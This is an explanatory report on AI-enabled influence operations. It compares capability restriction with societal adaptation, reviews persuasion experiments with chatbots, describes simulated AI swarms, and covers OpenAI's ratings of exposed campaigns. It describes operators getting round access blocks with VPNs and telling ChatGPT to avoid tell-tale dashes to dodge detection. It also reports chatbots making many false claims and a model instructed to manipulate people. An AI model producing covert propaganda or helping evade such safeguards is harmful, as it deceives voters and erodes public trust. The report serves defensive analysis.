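# Societal adaptation and capability restriction as responses to AI-enabled influence operations

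## Influence operations and the two kinds of response

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign audiences and their own citizens, using their own staff or hired firms. Operators now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write posts, translate them and handle much of a campaign's office work.

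Capability restriction and societal adaptation are two kinds of response to AI-enabled influence operations, and they compete for effort. Capability restriction is any measure that limits what an AI model will do or who can use it, such as a model declining to write propaganda or an AI company closing a propagandist's account. Societal adaptation is any measure that reduces the harm from a given AI capability without changing the capability or its spread, such as teaching people to recognise a manipulation technique or deleting fake accounts from a social network.

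### What counts as an influence operation

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define an influence operation as any covert or deceptive attempt to shift what a target audience thinks, whether the message is true or false and whoever sends it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by people who conceal their identity or intentions.

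The important deception, then, is about the source. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a "Social Research Center" that presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Russian operatives appeared to control it through a fabricated identity. They recruited local people who did research in good faith, apparently without knowing whom they were working for, and much of the centre's published material seems to have been their original work. The operators also forged leaked documents, but even an accurate paper on trade with India would have served the operation by lending credibility to the front.

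The Congressional Research Service (2021), which briefs the US Congress, uses "misinformation" for false information that people spread without meaning to mislead. Someone who shares a hoax in good faith is therefore not running an influence operation, though an operation may have planted the hoax. Open propaganda, such as a government's speeches and press releases, may be one-sided, but it differs from an influence operation because its source is known. Nimmo and Gleicher (2023), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022*, track covert operations and overt propaganda separately. They found that in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, covert Russian attempts related to the war increased, while overt activity by Russian state media reportedly fell after Meta took measures against it. The boundary between the two can blur, as Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New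 in Online Influence* points out. For example, a state broadcaster might openly publish a story that fake accounts then promote.

Defining influence operations by their hidden source lets a platform remove them without judging whether their posts are true. Meta, for example, removes such networks under its *Inauthentic behaviour* policy, which is based on the use of false identities and applies regardless of content or ideology.

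Goldstein and colleagues list two aims that operators may have instead of persuasion: getting people who already agree to act, and distracting an audience from an unwelcome story. A distracting post only has to get attention, so its quality matters much less.

### One operation from start to finish

Suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on a treaty over a river it shares with a neighbour. The neighbour's government wants voters to reject the treaty, so it hires a small marketing firm. The example is invented, but most of what the firm does has a counterpart in a real case.

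The firm first needs a model. The company behind its preferred chatbot doesn't serve the firm's country, so the staff connect through a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators who promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank, got access to ChatGPT this way. The firm could also use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines without the developer's supervision.

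The staff then use the chatbot to produce content. They type instructions in their own language, asking for posts in the voters' language without foreign turns of phrase. They also ask for replies to real users and a logo for a fictitious "River Policy Institute". The chatbot helps with routine tasks too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that requested code to automate logins across several platforms and had ChatGPT polish their work reports. The firm may not use AI at all for the articles on the institute's website. When OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's site, it found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

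The firm then spreads the material by posting from forty accounts that pose as local farmers and students, opening a Telegram channel, and sending an opinion piece to regional newspapers under the institute's name.

Reach, the number of real people outside the operation who see its content, is harder to achieve. Most of the posts get a handful of views, many of them from the firm's other accounts. Then one newspaper prints the opinion piece, and several thousand real voters read it. Investigators often use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI put the Burke campaign at the lower end of category three, and that two later operations got a four and a five.

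Whether anyone believes the message is a separate matter. Some readers of the opinion piece already opposed the treaty. A few change their minds. Others hear only of the later exposé and decide that every policy institute is probably a front. Clicks and shares don't show which group a reader belongs to, and Goldstein and colleagues call such figures inadequate proxies for influence. They also count lost trust as a form of impact, which even crude or detected campaigns can have. Some operators benefit when readers distrust every institute, though this harms everyone else.

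### Four places to intervene

Goldstein and colleagues organise the possible countermeasures around four things that a propagandist using a language model needs: someone to build a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience open to influence. A defender can intervene at each of these points. The table lists the main measures by the requirement they target.

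| Point of intervention | What the river-treaty firm needs | Measures that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | A model that writes convincing text in the voters' language | Trained refusals, watermarks |
| Model access | Steady use of that model | Filters, account bans, regional blocks, identity checks, withheld weights |
| Content dissemination | Accounts, a website, a newspaper willing to print | Platform removals, provenance records, AI labels, public exposure |
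| Belief formation | Voters it can sway | Prebunking, media literacy teaching, corrections |

A refusal is a model declining a request because of its training or an added filter, so refusals fall partly under design and partly under access. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI output that a detector can recognise, and a provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing how, when and with what tool someone made it. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. Inoculation is prebunking that includes a weakened, refuted example of the manipulation. Media literacy teaching is broader and aims at discernment, the ability to tell true content from false. It has failed if it leaves people suspicious of everything, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that overstating the danger of misinformation can cause this general suspicion.

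The measures' weaknesses differ by stage. Goldstein and colleagues raise the same objection to almost every measure at the first two stages, which is that the propagandist can switch to another model. This substitution makes restriction a collective action problem, since one strict company achieves little if its competitors are lax or an open-weight model is good enough. They accept that restriction still hinders propagandists somewhat as long as the best supervised models stay well ahead of the freely available ones. Measures at the dissemination stage work regardless of which model the operator chose, unless they rely on a mark that the model leaves. But they only work on platforms that cooperate, and they mostly can't reach encrypted channels. Measures at the belief stage work against both human-written and AI-written propaganda, but they do little against distraction.

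The same work rates each measure on technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and impact, and finds none that does well on all four. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would end the problem but nobody can do it, while warning people about such text is easy but does much less. The ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, and they date from early 2023, when there was little record of operators using chatbots.

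As Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge, the four points also leave out both the operator's intentions, which a threat of retaliation or a norm among states might change, and what happens after people believe the message.

### Restriction, adaptation and an election

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a second framework, which covers both gaps. It divides the path from an AI system to damage into five steps. Developers create a capability (development), users gain access to it (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could do harm (use), a first harmful event follows (initial harm), and that event has further consequences (impact).

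Interventions termed "capability-modifying" act before a capability is developed or spreads, and correspond closely to capability restriction. Adaptation covers all later interventions, and its definition takes as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and building flood defences. A rough test that follows from the definition is whether a measure would still help if every propagandist already had the model. Teaching people to spot fake experts might still help, but blocking access to the model by region would not.

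Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation into three forms, according to whether it comes before the harmful use, the initial harm or the impact. In one of their examples, election manipulation, the harmful use is making synthetic media to mislead voters. The initial harm is that voters hold false views about the election that they would not otherwise hold, for instance about what a candidate said or where to vote. The impact is a result that departs from what voters want, along with distrust of elections and possibly instability.

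*Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more expensive. Governments can criminalise election interference, and platforms can require proof that a human is opening an account. In the river-treaty case, such a proof requirement would make the forty fake farmer and student accounts more expensive to set up.

*Defence* means trying to keep AI-enabled influence operations from succeeding, on the assumption that they will happen. It includes public awareness campaigns, provenance records, tools that detect AI content, and notes that add context to misleading posts. It also includes an editor looking up the River Policy Institute and finding that its experts don't exist.

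*Remedy* means limiting the consequences after voters have been misled. Bernardi and colleagues suggest open, impartial investigations and, in extreme cases with strong evidence, rerunning the vote. They cite precedents in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia, but urge caution.

The example treats false belief as the initial harm, so it describes persuasion well but distraction badly. An operation that buries a scandal under trivia may leave nobody with a false view. Bernardi and colleagues offer the list of measures as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that any of them works. They argue that restriction will become less feasible as training gets cheaper, but they present adaptation as a complement to it, not a replacement. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account of the same framework, compares AI with the car. It credits seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes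 to drink-driving with reducing road deaths from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing.

### Measures that sit on the border

Watermarking combines capability restriction and adaptation. A developer has to build the signal into the model or its output, so Bernardi and colleagues list watermarking among the safeguards that a company can apply when it controls access. But a watermark doesn't stop the model from writing anything. It helps only if a platform runs the detector and somebody acts on the result, which is adaptation. It also shares the main weakness of restriction, because the river-treaty firm can switch to a model that leaves no mark. Provenance records also depend on outsiders reading them, and text loses its record when someone copies it out of a file and pastes it into a post.

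The phrase "account ban" covers two different measures. When OpenAI closes a ChatGPT account, the operator loses access to a model, at least until it finds another. When Meta deletes a fake Facebook profile, the operator can still generate text but loses a channel for distributing it, so this kind of ban counts as adaptation rather than capability restriction.

Some restrictions also help society adapt. OpenAI's investigators started with a set of AI-generated social media posts and traced them to the whole Burke Institute front, most of which had been put together without ChatGPT. Besides restricting the operation by banning its accounts, OpenAI published its findings, which editors, platforms and readers could use against the parts of the campaign that the ban couldn't affect. A company can only do this if it can see what its users are doing, and the developer of an open-weight model can't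 see that.

Comparing the two kinds of response means asking which measures prevent more harm, what burdens they impose, and which operators they work against. The number of accounts closed or pupils taught does not measure harm prevented. It is also unclear how much harm there is to prevent. AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question. The two responses also burden different people. Restriction burdens legitimate users whose requests look suspicious, while clumsy adaptation can make the public doubt honest sources. Operators also differ in how easily they can be stopped. A hired firm with one chatbot subscription may give up when it loses the account. Others already use several models at different points in their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting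 malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports, and Goldstein and colleagues see little that would stop a well-resourced state from building its own model.

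## What AI changes in an influence operation

People ran influence operations long before language models existed, so the harm from AI is whatever it adds to what operators could already do. AI can make content cheaper to produce, write persuasive text, persuade people in conversation, and manage accounts and staff work. Researchers have measured cheaper output in a real Russian operation and persuasion in large experiments with paid participants, but their evidence on management is little more than scattered traces and a simulation.

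### Cheaper output

Before AI, producing a large volume of original content required a large staff. At its height during the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, which took a team of 400 people, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

DCWeekly is a rare case in which researchers could see an influence operation's output before and after it adopted AI. The website posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian campaign that planted false stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site had posted before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied its stories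 word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day the wording was new, and one of the first articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the preceding months. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with the slump would have exaggerated the gain. They can't rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time.

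The range of topics grew too. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each article's share of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is topic i's share. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mix within each article, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics, but the change in its sources also suggests that it did. DCWeekly began to draw on Fox News and on a wider set of Russian state media, which the AI translated into English.

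DCWeekly had hardly any writers for AI to replace, so replacing them does little to explain the 2.4-fold rise. Copying articles was already easy. AI let the operators reword them so that a search engine couldn't trace the text, and choose their slant. Notes that the model left in some articles show that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about the US government and NATO, which let them turn an ordinary news report into propaganda. The people behind the Burke Institute, whose website consisted almost entirely of copied articles, had neither advantage.

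The larger volume didn't make the articles less convincing. Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets substantially increased agreement with an article's main claim. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible either way.

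None of this shows that more people read DCWeekly. The stories that spread widely were about a dozen fabrications, such as a claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that claim. Wack and colleagues think the rest of the site's content mainly served to make it look like a real newspaper. AI made that content cheaper to produce and more varied, but the operators still had to get people to share the fabricated stories.

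### Persuasive text

The first good test of AI-written propaganda was run in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3 write articles on the same subjects, giving it a sentence or two from the original as the topic and three unrelated pieces of propaganda as models of style. They then surveyed 8,221 American adults. Among those who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with an article's main claim. Reading a GPT-3 article raised agreement to 43.5%, and reading the original raised it to 47.4%.

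A little human help made the GPT-3 articles as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and excluding them raised agreement to 45.6%. If a fluent English speaker had also improved the instructions and picked the best of three articles on each subject, agreement would have been 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the result is best read as a minimum for how well models can write propaganda. It is a poor guide to how far propaganda moves opinion in general, because respondents gave their views on a claim they had just read, and few can have had firm opinions beforehand on, say, whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US–Mexico border. But AI-written text can also move people on familiar issues. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and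 colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, which found shifts on subjects as polarised as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

In both direct comparisons, AI text was about as persuasive as material from real campaigns. Operators gain mostly by saving labour, and those with no fluent writer of the target language gain the most.

### Persuasive conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much more persuasive a conversation is than a written message. British adults rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model,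 and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The study's figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about seven points.

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. Its experiments come closer to a covert operation, because participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

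All three studies used scales from 0 to 100. An effect of nine points is an average movement along the scale and does not mean that nine people in a hundred switched sides.

| Study | Participants | Effect straight after the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | 9.4 points on average, 15.9 for the most persuasive set-up | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
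| Voter dialogues, 2025 | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | About 2 to 4 points in the US and 10 in Canada and Poland, among voters who favoured the other side | About a third after one month (US) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 in the UK, of whom 2,782 answered the follow-up on political attitudes | 12.9 points among those followed up | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

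The American results differed by candidate. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points towards Donald Trump. A co-author of the study gives the second figure as 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Opinions of two such well-known candidates may have been hard to shift. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

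The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual claims. When Lin and colleagues stopped the models from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average in the 2025 British study. The share of false claims rose with the number of claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and got 29.7% of them wrong, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to make things up didn't increase the effect. Participants hardly noticed them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

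An operator may not need the best model to get these effects. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The result weakens the case for capability restriction only partly, because the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations with recorded outcomes. A propagandist copying the method without OpenAI's help would need a substitute for that model and a similar stock of conversations.

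Most of this research tests persuasion by argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) instead tests manipulation, defined as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in sessions about public policy, finance or health. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use particular manipulative techniques, others talked to the same model given a hidden goal but told not to deceive, and a control group read one-sided information cards. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though results varied by subject and country. Using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make it more successful. Participants gave their final views right after the conversation and were then debriefed, so the results show only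 immediate effects.

### Why the effects shrink outside an experiment

Participants in these studies agreed to take part, and most were paid. Social media users can scroll past an influence operation's post without reading it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, describe persuasion as a two-step process in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. Experiments like those above guarantee that participants receive the message, and measure whether they accept it.

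Chen and colleagues tried to measure what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiments, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained some weeks later. At these rates, the firm in the river-treaty example would gain about 44 lasting supporters for every 100,000 voters who saw its offer. Even this estimate assumes that people who respond to an advertisement are as easy to persuade as survey participants.

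Advertisements are also less persuasive outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable advertisement on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary advertising, but they applied the lowest expert answer, 1%, to the advertisement and did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

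Models have become better persuaders since then. Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models were more persuasive than standard advertisements in two survey experiments. This improvement affects only acceptance, since a more persuasive chatbot has no effect on the 99 people who ignore the invitation.

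A covert operation doesn't need an invitation, however, because a fake account can reply to someone who is already arguing about the treaty. Software can do this in thousands of discussions at once. According to a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, covert campaigns reportedly hold such two-way conversations already. Their results also suggest that passing for human would make the models less persuasive. The models normally sent 294 words in under a second, which would look odd from an account posing as a farmer. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, participants found them more humanlike, but the models' advantage over champion debaters who had trained against the AI fell from 4.1 points to zero. So a chatbot that passes for a person may be no more persuasive than an excellent human debater, though that is still a large improvement for a small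 firm that could never hire one.

It would also have to hold people's attention. The conversations in those experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Since most of the effect fades within months, an operator might need to talk to the same voters repeatedly or shortly before the vote. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

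### Managing accounts and staff work

Operators can connect a language model to memory, software tools and social media accounts so that it works as an agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. An AI swarm is a group of such agents that keep stable identities and pursue a shared campaign goal. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts swarms with the two older ways of running fake accounts: simple bots, which were cheap but repetitive and poor at conversation, and human operators, who were plausible but slow and expensive.

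In the river-treaty case, the firm could give each of its forty accounts its own agent, which would keep track of the farmer's home village and what he said last week. Another agent could monitor which arguments draw replies and instruct the others. No two accounts would need to post the same text, so a platform that looks for copied messages would find none. To detect the operation, it would have to look at how the accounts behave together over time.

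The documented uses of AI in real operations are more modest. DCWeekly's operators had AI score possible source articles for importance, and Wack and colleagues presume that the operators used the scores to help decide what to publish. User accounts in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked for login code and polished work reports. In both cases, AI took over individual office tasks, and people presumably still connected them.

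IO Factory, which Olejnik and colleagues presented in August 2026, simulates the fully coordinated version. Its artificial social network has three kinds of AI agent. "Civilians" stand in for ordinary users, "operators" run the campaign's accounts, and a "manager" reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance. The campaign has ten phases, from studying the audience to adapting the message and evaluating the result.

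A post can affect a civilian only if it becomes visible to that civilian and enters the record as an exposure. A language model then judges what the post says about, for instance, trust in public institutions, and a fixed formula changes the civilian's score on a scale from 0 to 10:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u weights how readily the civilian changes. The factor r shrinks when the civilian has seen the same post before, λ sets the general speed of change for the topic, d gives the direction of change, and γ is the judge's confidence. If any factor is zero, the post has no effect on the civilian.

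Olejnik and colleagues ran their main experiments with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and compared each run with a matched run that had no campaign. Over 13 such pairs, the campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. In a separate design, it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. About half of the civilians interacted with an operator in some way.

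Olejnik and colleagues make clear that these numbers do not measure real persuasion. No human read the posts. A model estimated how persuasive they were, and a rule the researchers wrote converted that estimate into a change of opinion. The statistically significant differences show only that the simulation behaves consistently. The simulation also had one operator for every ten civilians, a far higher ratio than the river-treaty firm could achieve against a national electorate. It is more informative about organisation, because Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, planned the campaign and ran a thousand accounts through all ten phases. On a real platform, those accounts would also have to pass checks on who opens them.

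### State content in chatbot answers

Propaganda can also reach people through chatbots that no propagandist operates. The Moscow-based Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers suspect that the network aims to get pro-Kremlin claims into models' training data and chatbots' answers. How often this works is disputed. The number of articles doesn't show how often, because a chatbot's answer also depends on the question, whether the chatbot searches the web, and what else has been published on the subject. The evidence is better for a slower effect that needs no covert network. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, cited in *InfoOps Bench*, found that state control of the media already shapes models' answers through their training data. Models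 rate the governments of countries with tighter media control more favourably when asked in the national language. Refusals and account bans do little against either route, because the person asking is an ordinary user with an innocent request. A developer would have to change what the model learns from or which websites it consults.

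## How far the operations reported by AI companies reached

Most of the influence operations that AI companies have exposed reached few real people. The exceptions placed articles in news outlets, posted from accounts that already had large followings, or tricked local people into helping. OpenAI has published the most cases. It had exposed 30 covert operations in about two and a half years by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic has published others. Both companies can read an operator's instructions to the model, which outside researchers rarely see, but they must piece together the rest of the operation from public traces and what the operators tell the chatbot.

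### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It rates an operation by how far its content has spread between online communities, between platforms, from social media into the news, and finally into the speech of prominent people or government decisions. The table applies the scale to the river-treaty firm.

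| Category | What has happened | In the river-treaty case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform | The fake farmers post on one social network and mostly reply to each other |
| 2 | It is on several platforms but no outside community picks it up, or it reaches several communities on a single platform | The firm adds a Telegram channel, which real voters ignore |
| 3 | It spreads through several communities on several platforms | Real farming groups on Facebook and Telegram share the posts |
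| 4 | Mainstream news outlets carry it | A regional newspaper prints the opinion piece |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | A party leader quotes the piece in a speech |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The government postpones the referendum |

The categories are ranks and do not measure audience size. A single article in a small newspaper can raise an operation to category four even if hardly anyone reads it, while a post that a million people see on one platform may leave its operation in category two. The advantage is that investigators can usually find out whether a newspaper printed something, but rarely how many people read it.

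### OpenAI's ratings from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI published its first ratings in May 2024 and put none of the five operations it had found above category two. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) states that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. One of the five was Spamouflage, a Chinese network that researchers had followed since 2019. According to The Atlas News' *Threat intelligence report shows ChatGPT use in influence operations* (2024), some of the network's accounts and articles showed high engagement, but none of it came from real people, and AI-generated content had not changed that.

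Nimmo explained the low ratings in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024), saying that AI helped the operators write more and translate better but did not help them distribute the results credibly. None of the five operations relied on AI-generated content alone. Nimmo also warned against complacency, because a failing operation can suddenly start to spread.

The later ratings are more varied.

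| Report | Operation | Category | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, including Spamouflage | None above 2 | At most several platforms, without real communities picking it up |
| October 2024 | Stop News | 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| June 2025 | Vague Focus | Low 2 | Several platforms, with little sharing by real people |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Top of 3 | Widely on X and Telegram, but not into mainstream news |
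| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Low 4 | Regional news sites in Argentina |
| February 2026 | No Bell | Low 4 | News sites in several African countries |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | 1 | X only |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Several platforms, with some signs of real followers |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | 4 for its articles, 2 for its comments | About a dozen online outlets |
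| October 2026 | Dark Clark | 5 | News media in several countries, with fact-checks and official denials |

The highest rating rose from two to five in under two and a half years, but this is weak evidence that operations in general are reaching further. The table covers fewer than half of the 30 operations, and Johnson notes that few of the operations OpenAI tracks rate above a one or a two. The lowest rating in the table, for Tech and Tariffs, is also one of the most recent. Its accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, and OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts.

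Some operators may not need a large audience to stay in business, because a firm hired to run covert campaigns can bill its client for posts and videos that nobody watches. Stop News returned in 2025 with more short videos and a brand called Newstop Africa. Its promotional articles mentioned the brand alongside legitimate news outlets, probably to make it look credible. The same ChatGPT users also wrote advertisements for what looked like Russian companies, including some for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI (2025) considers this consistent with a commercial firm that runs covert campaigns for hire alongside ordinary advertising.

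### Two posts from one prompt

The Fish Food operation is the clearest evidence on what determines reach because it comes close to a natural experiment. It supplied content to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and to accounts on X and Telegram with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one occasion when an operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

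The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the same model had written both tweets in response to the same instruction, OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI.

Follower counts explain only part of the gap in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. At the larger account's rate of one view for every four followers, the smaller account would have got about 200 views. The tweets' wording, their timing or X's ranking of posts may explain the rest. The comparison uses only the two extremes of a batch of six, and a view doesn't show that anyone read the tweet or agreed with it.

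The case still bears on the choice between restriction and adaptation. The large account could have written its own tweet or copied one, and many of its followers would probably have seen that too. The small account had the same access to ChatGPT's output but reached almost nobody. In this case the scarce resource was followers, and a company can't take those away by closing a ChatGPT account.

Fish Food's operators had bigger plans, and asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell and to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals and no mainstream news outlet amplifying Fish Food's content, so it kept the operation's rating at three.

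### News placement with almost no online following

Trolling Stone and No Bell got higher ratings than Fish Food with a tiny fraction of its online audience.

The Trolling Stone operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader who had been under arrest in Argentina. Its operators worked from several countries, including Armenia, Uruguay and Pakistan, where a firm for hire was involved. They ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and were instructed to post 20 times a day from every fake account. The pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions. Most of the fake comments were replies to the operation's own articles. *Rolling Stone Argentina* had published a critical article on Rudnev, so the operation also commented on the magazine's posts about music, where one reader replied in confusion.

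Regional news outlets in Argentina nevertheless appear to have published some of the operation's articles, so it was rated a low four. OpenAI could not determine how the operators submitted the articles or why the outlets accepted them.

No Bell, which probably originated in Russia, did much the same in Africa. It is named after an article the operator wrote to annoy Donald Trump's team, which proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three new ones had almost none. It did better with a fictitious expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators found 53 articles under that name. They found no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research archive or the university's library, and his supposed photograph matched the profile of a law student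 in St Petersburg.

An editor could have made the same searches before printing the first article. The operator's use of AI was harder to spot, partly because the operator sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid the long dashes that many readers associate with chatbots. One Ghanaian site published a version in which somebody had deleted the dashes, leaving the sentences garbled.

OpenAI concludes from the 30 operations it reported that those which get content into real news outlets tend to reach further than those which rely on fake social media accounts. If reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, because an operation moves to category four when a mainstream news outlet carries its content. The ranking can mislead. One Fish Food tweet probably appeared on more screens than everything Trolling Stone posted on Facebook, and some small news sites may have fewer readers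 than a large X account.

### How Dark Clark used real institutions

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that went further. Dark Clark was the Russian operation behind the Social Research Center, a front that employed unwitting researchers in Latin America. The operators used the name "Mia Clark" to hire, pay and direct the researchers. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre.

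The Social Research Center's real staff made this front harder to expose than the Burke Institute, which listed prominent scholars as its experts. At least three were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and none of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. A journalist could have discovered that with one phone call, while a call to the Social Research Center would have reached a real researcher who believed in the work.

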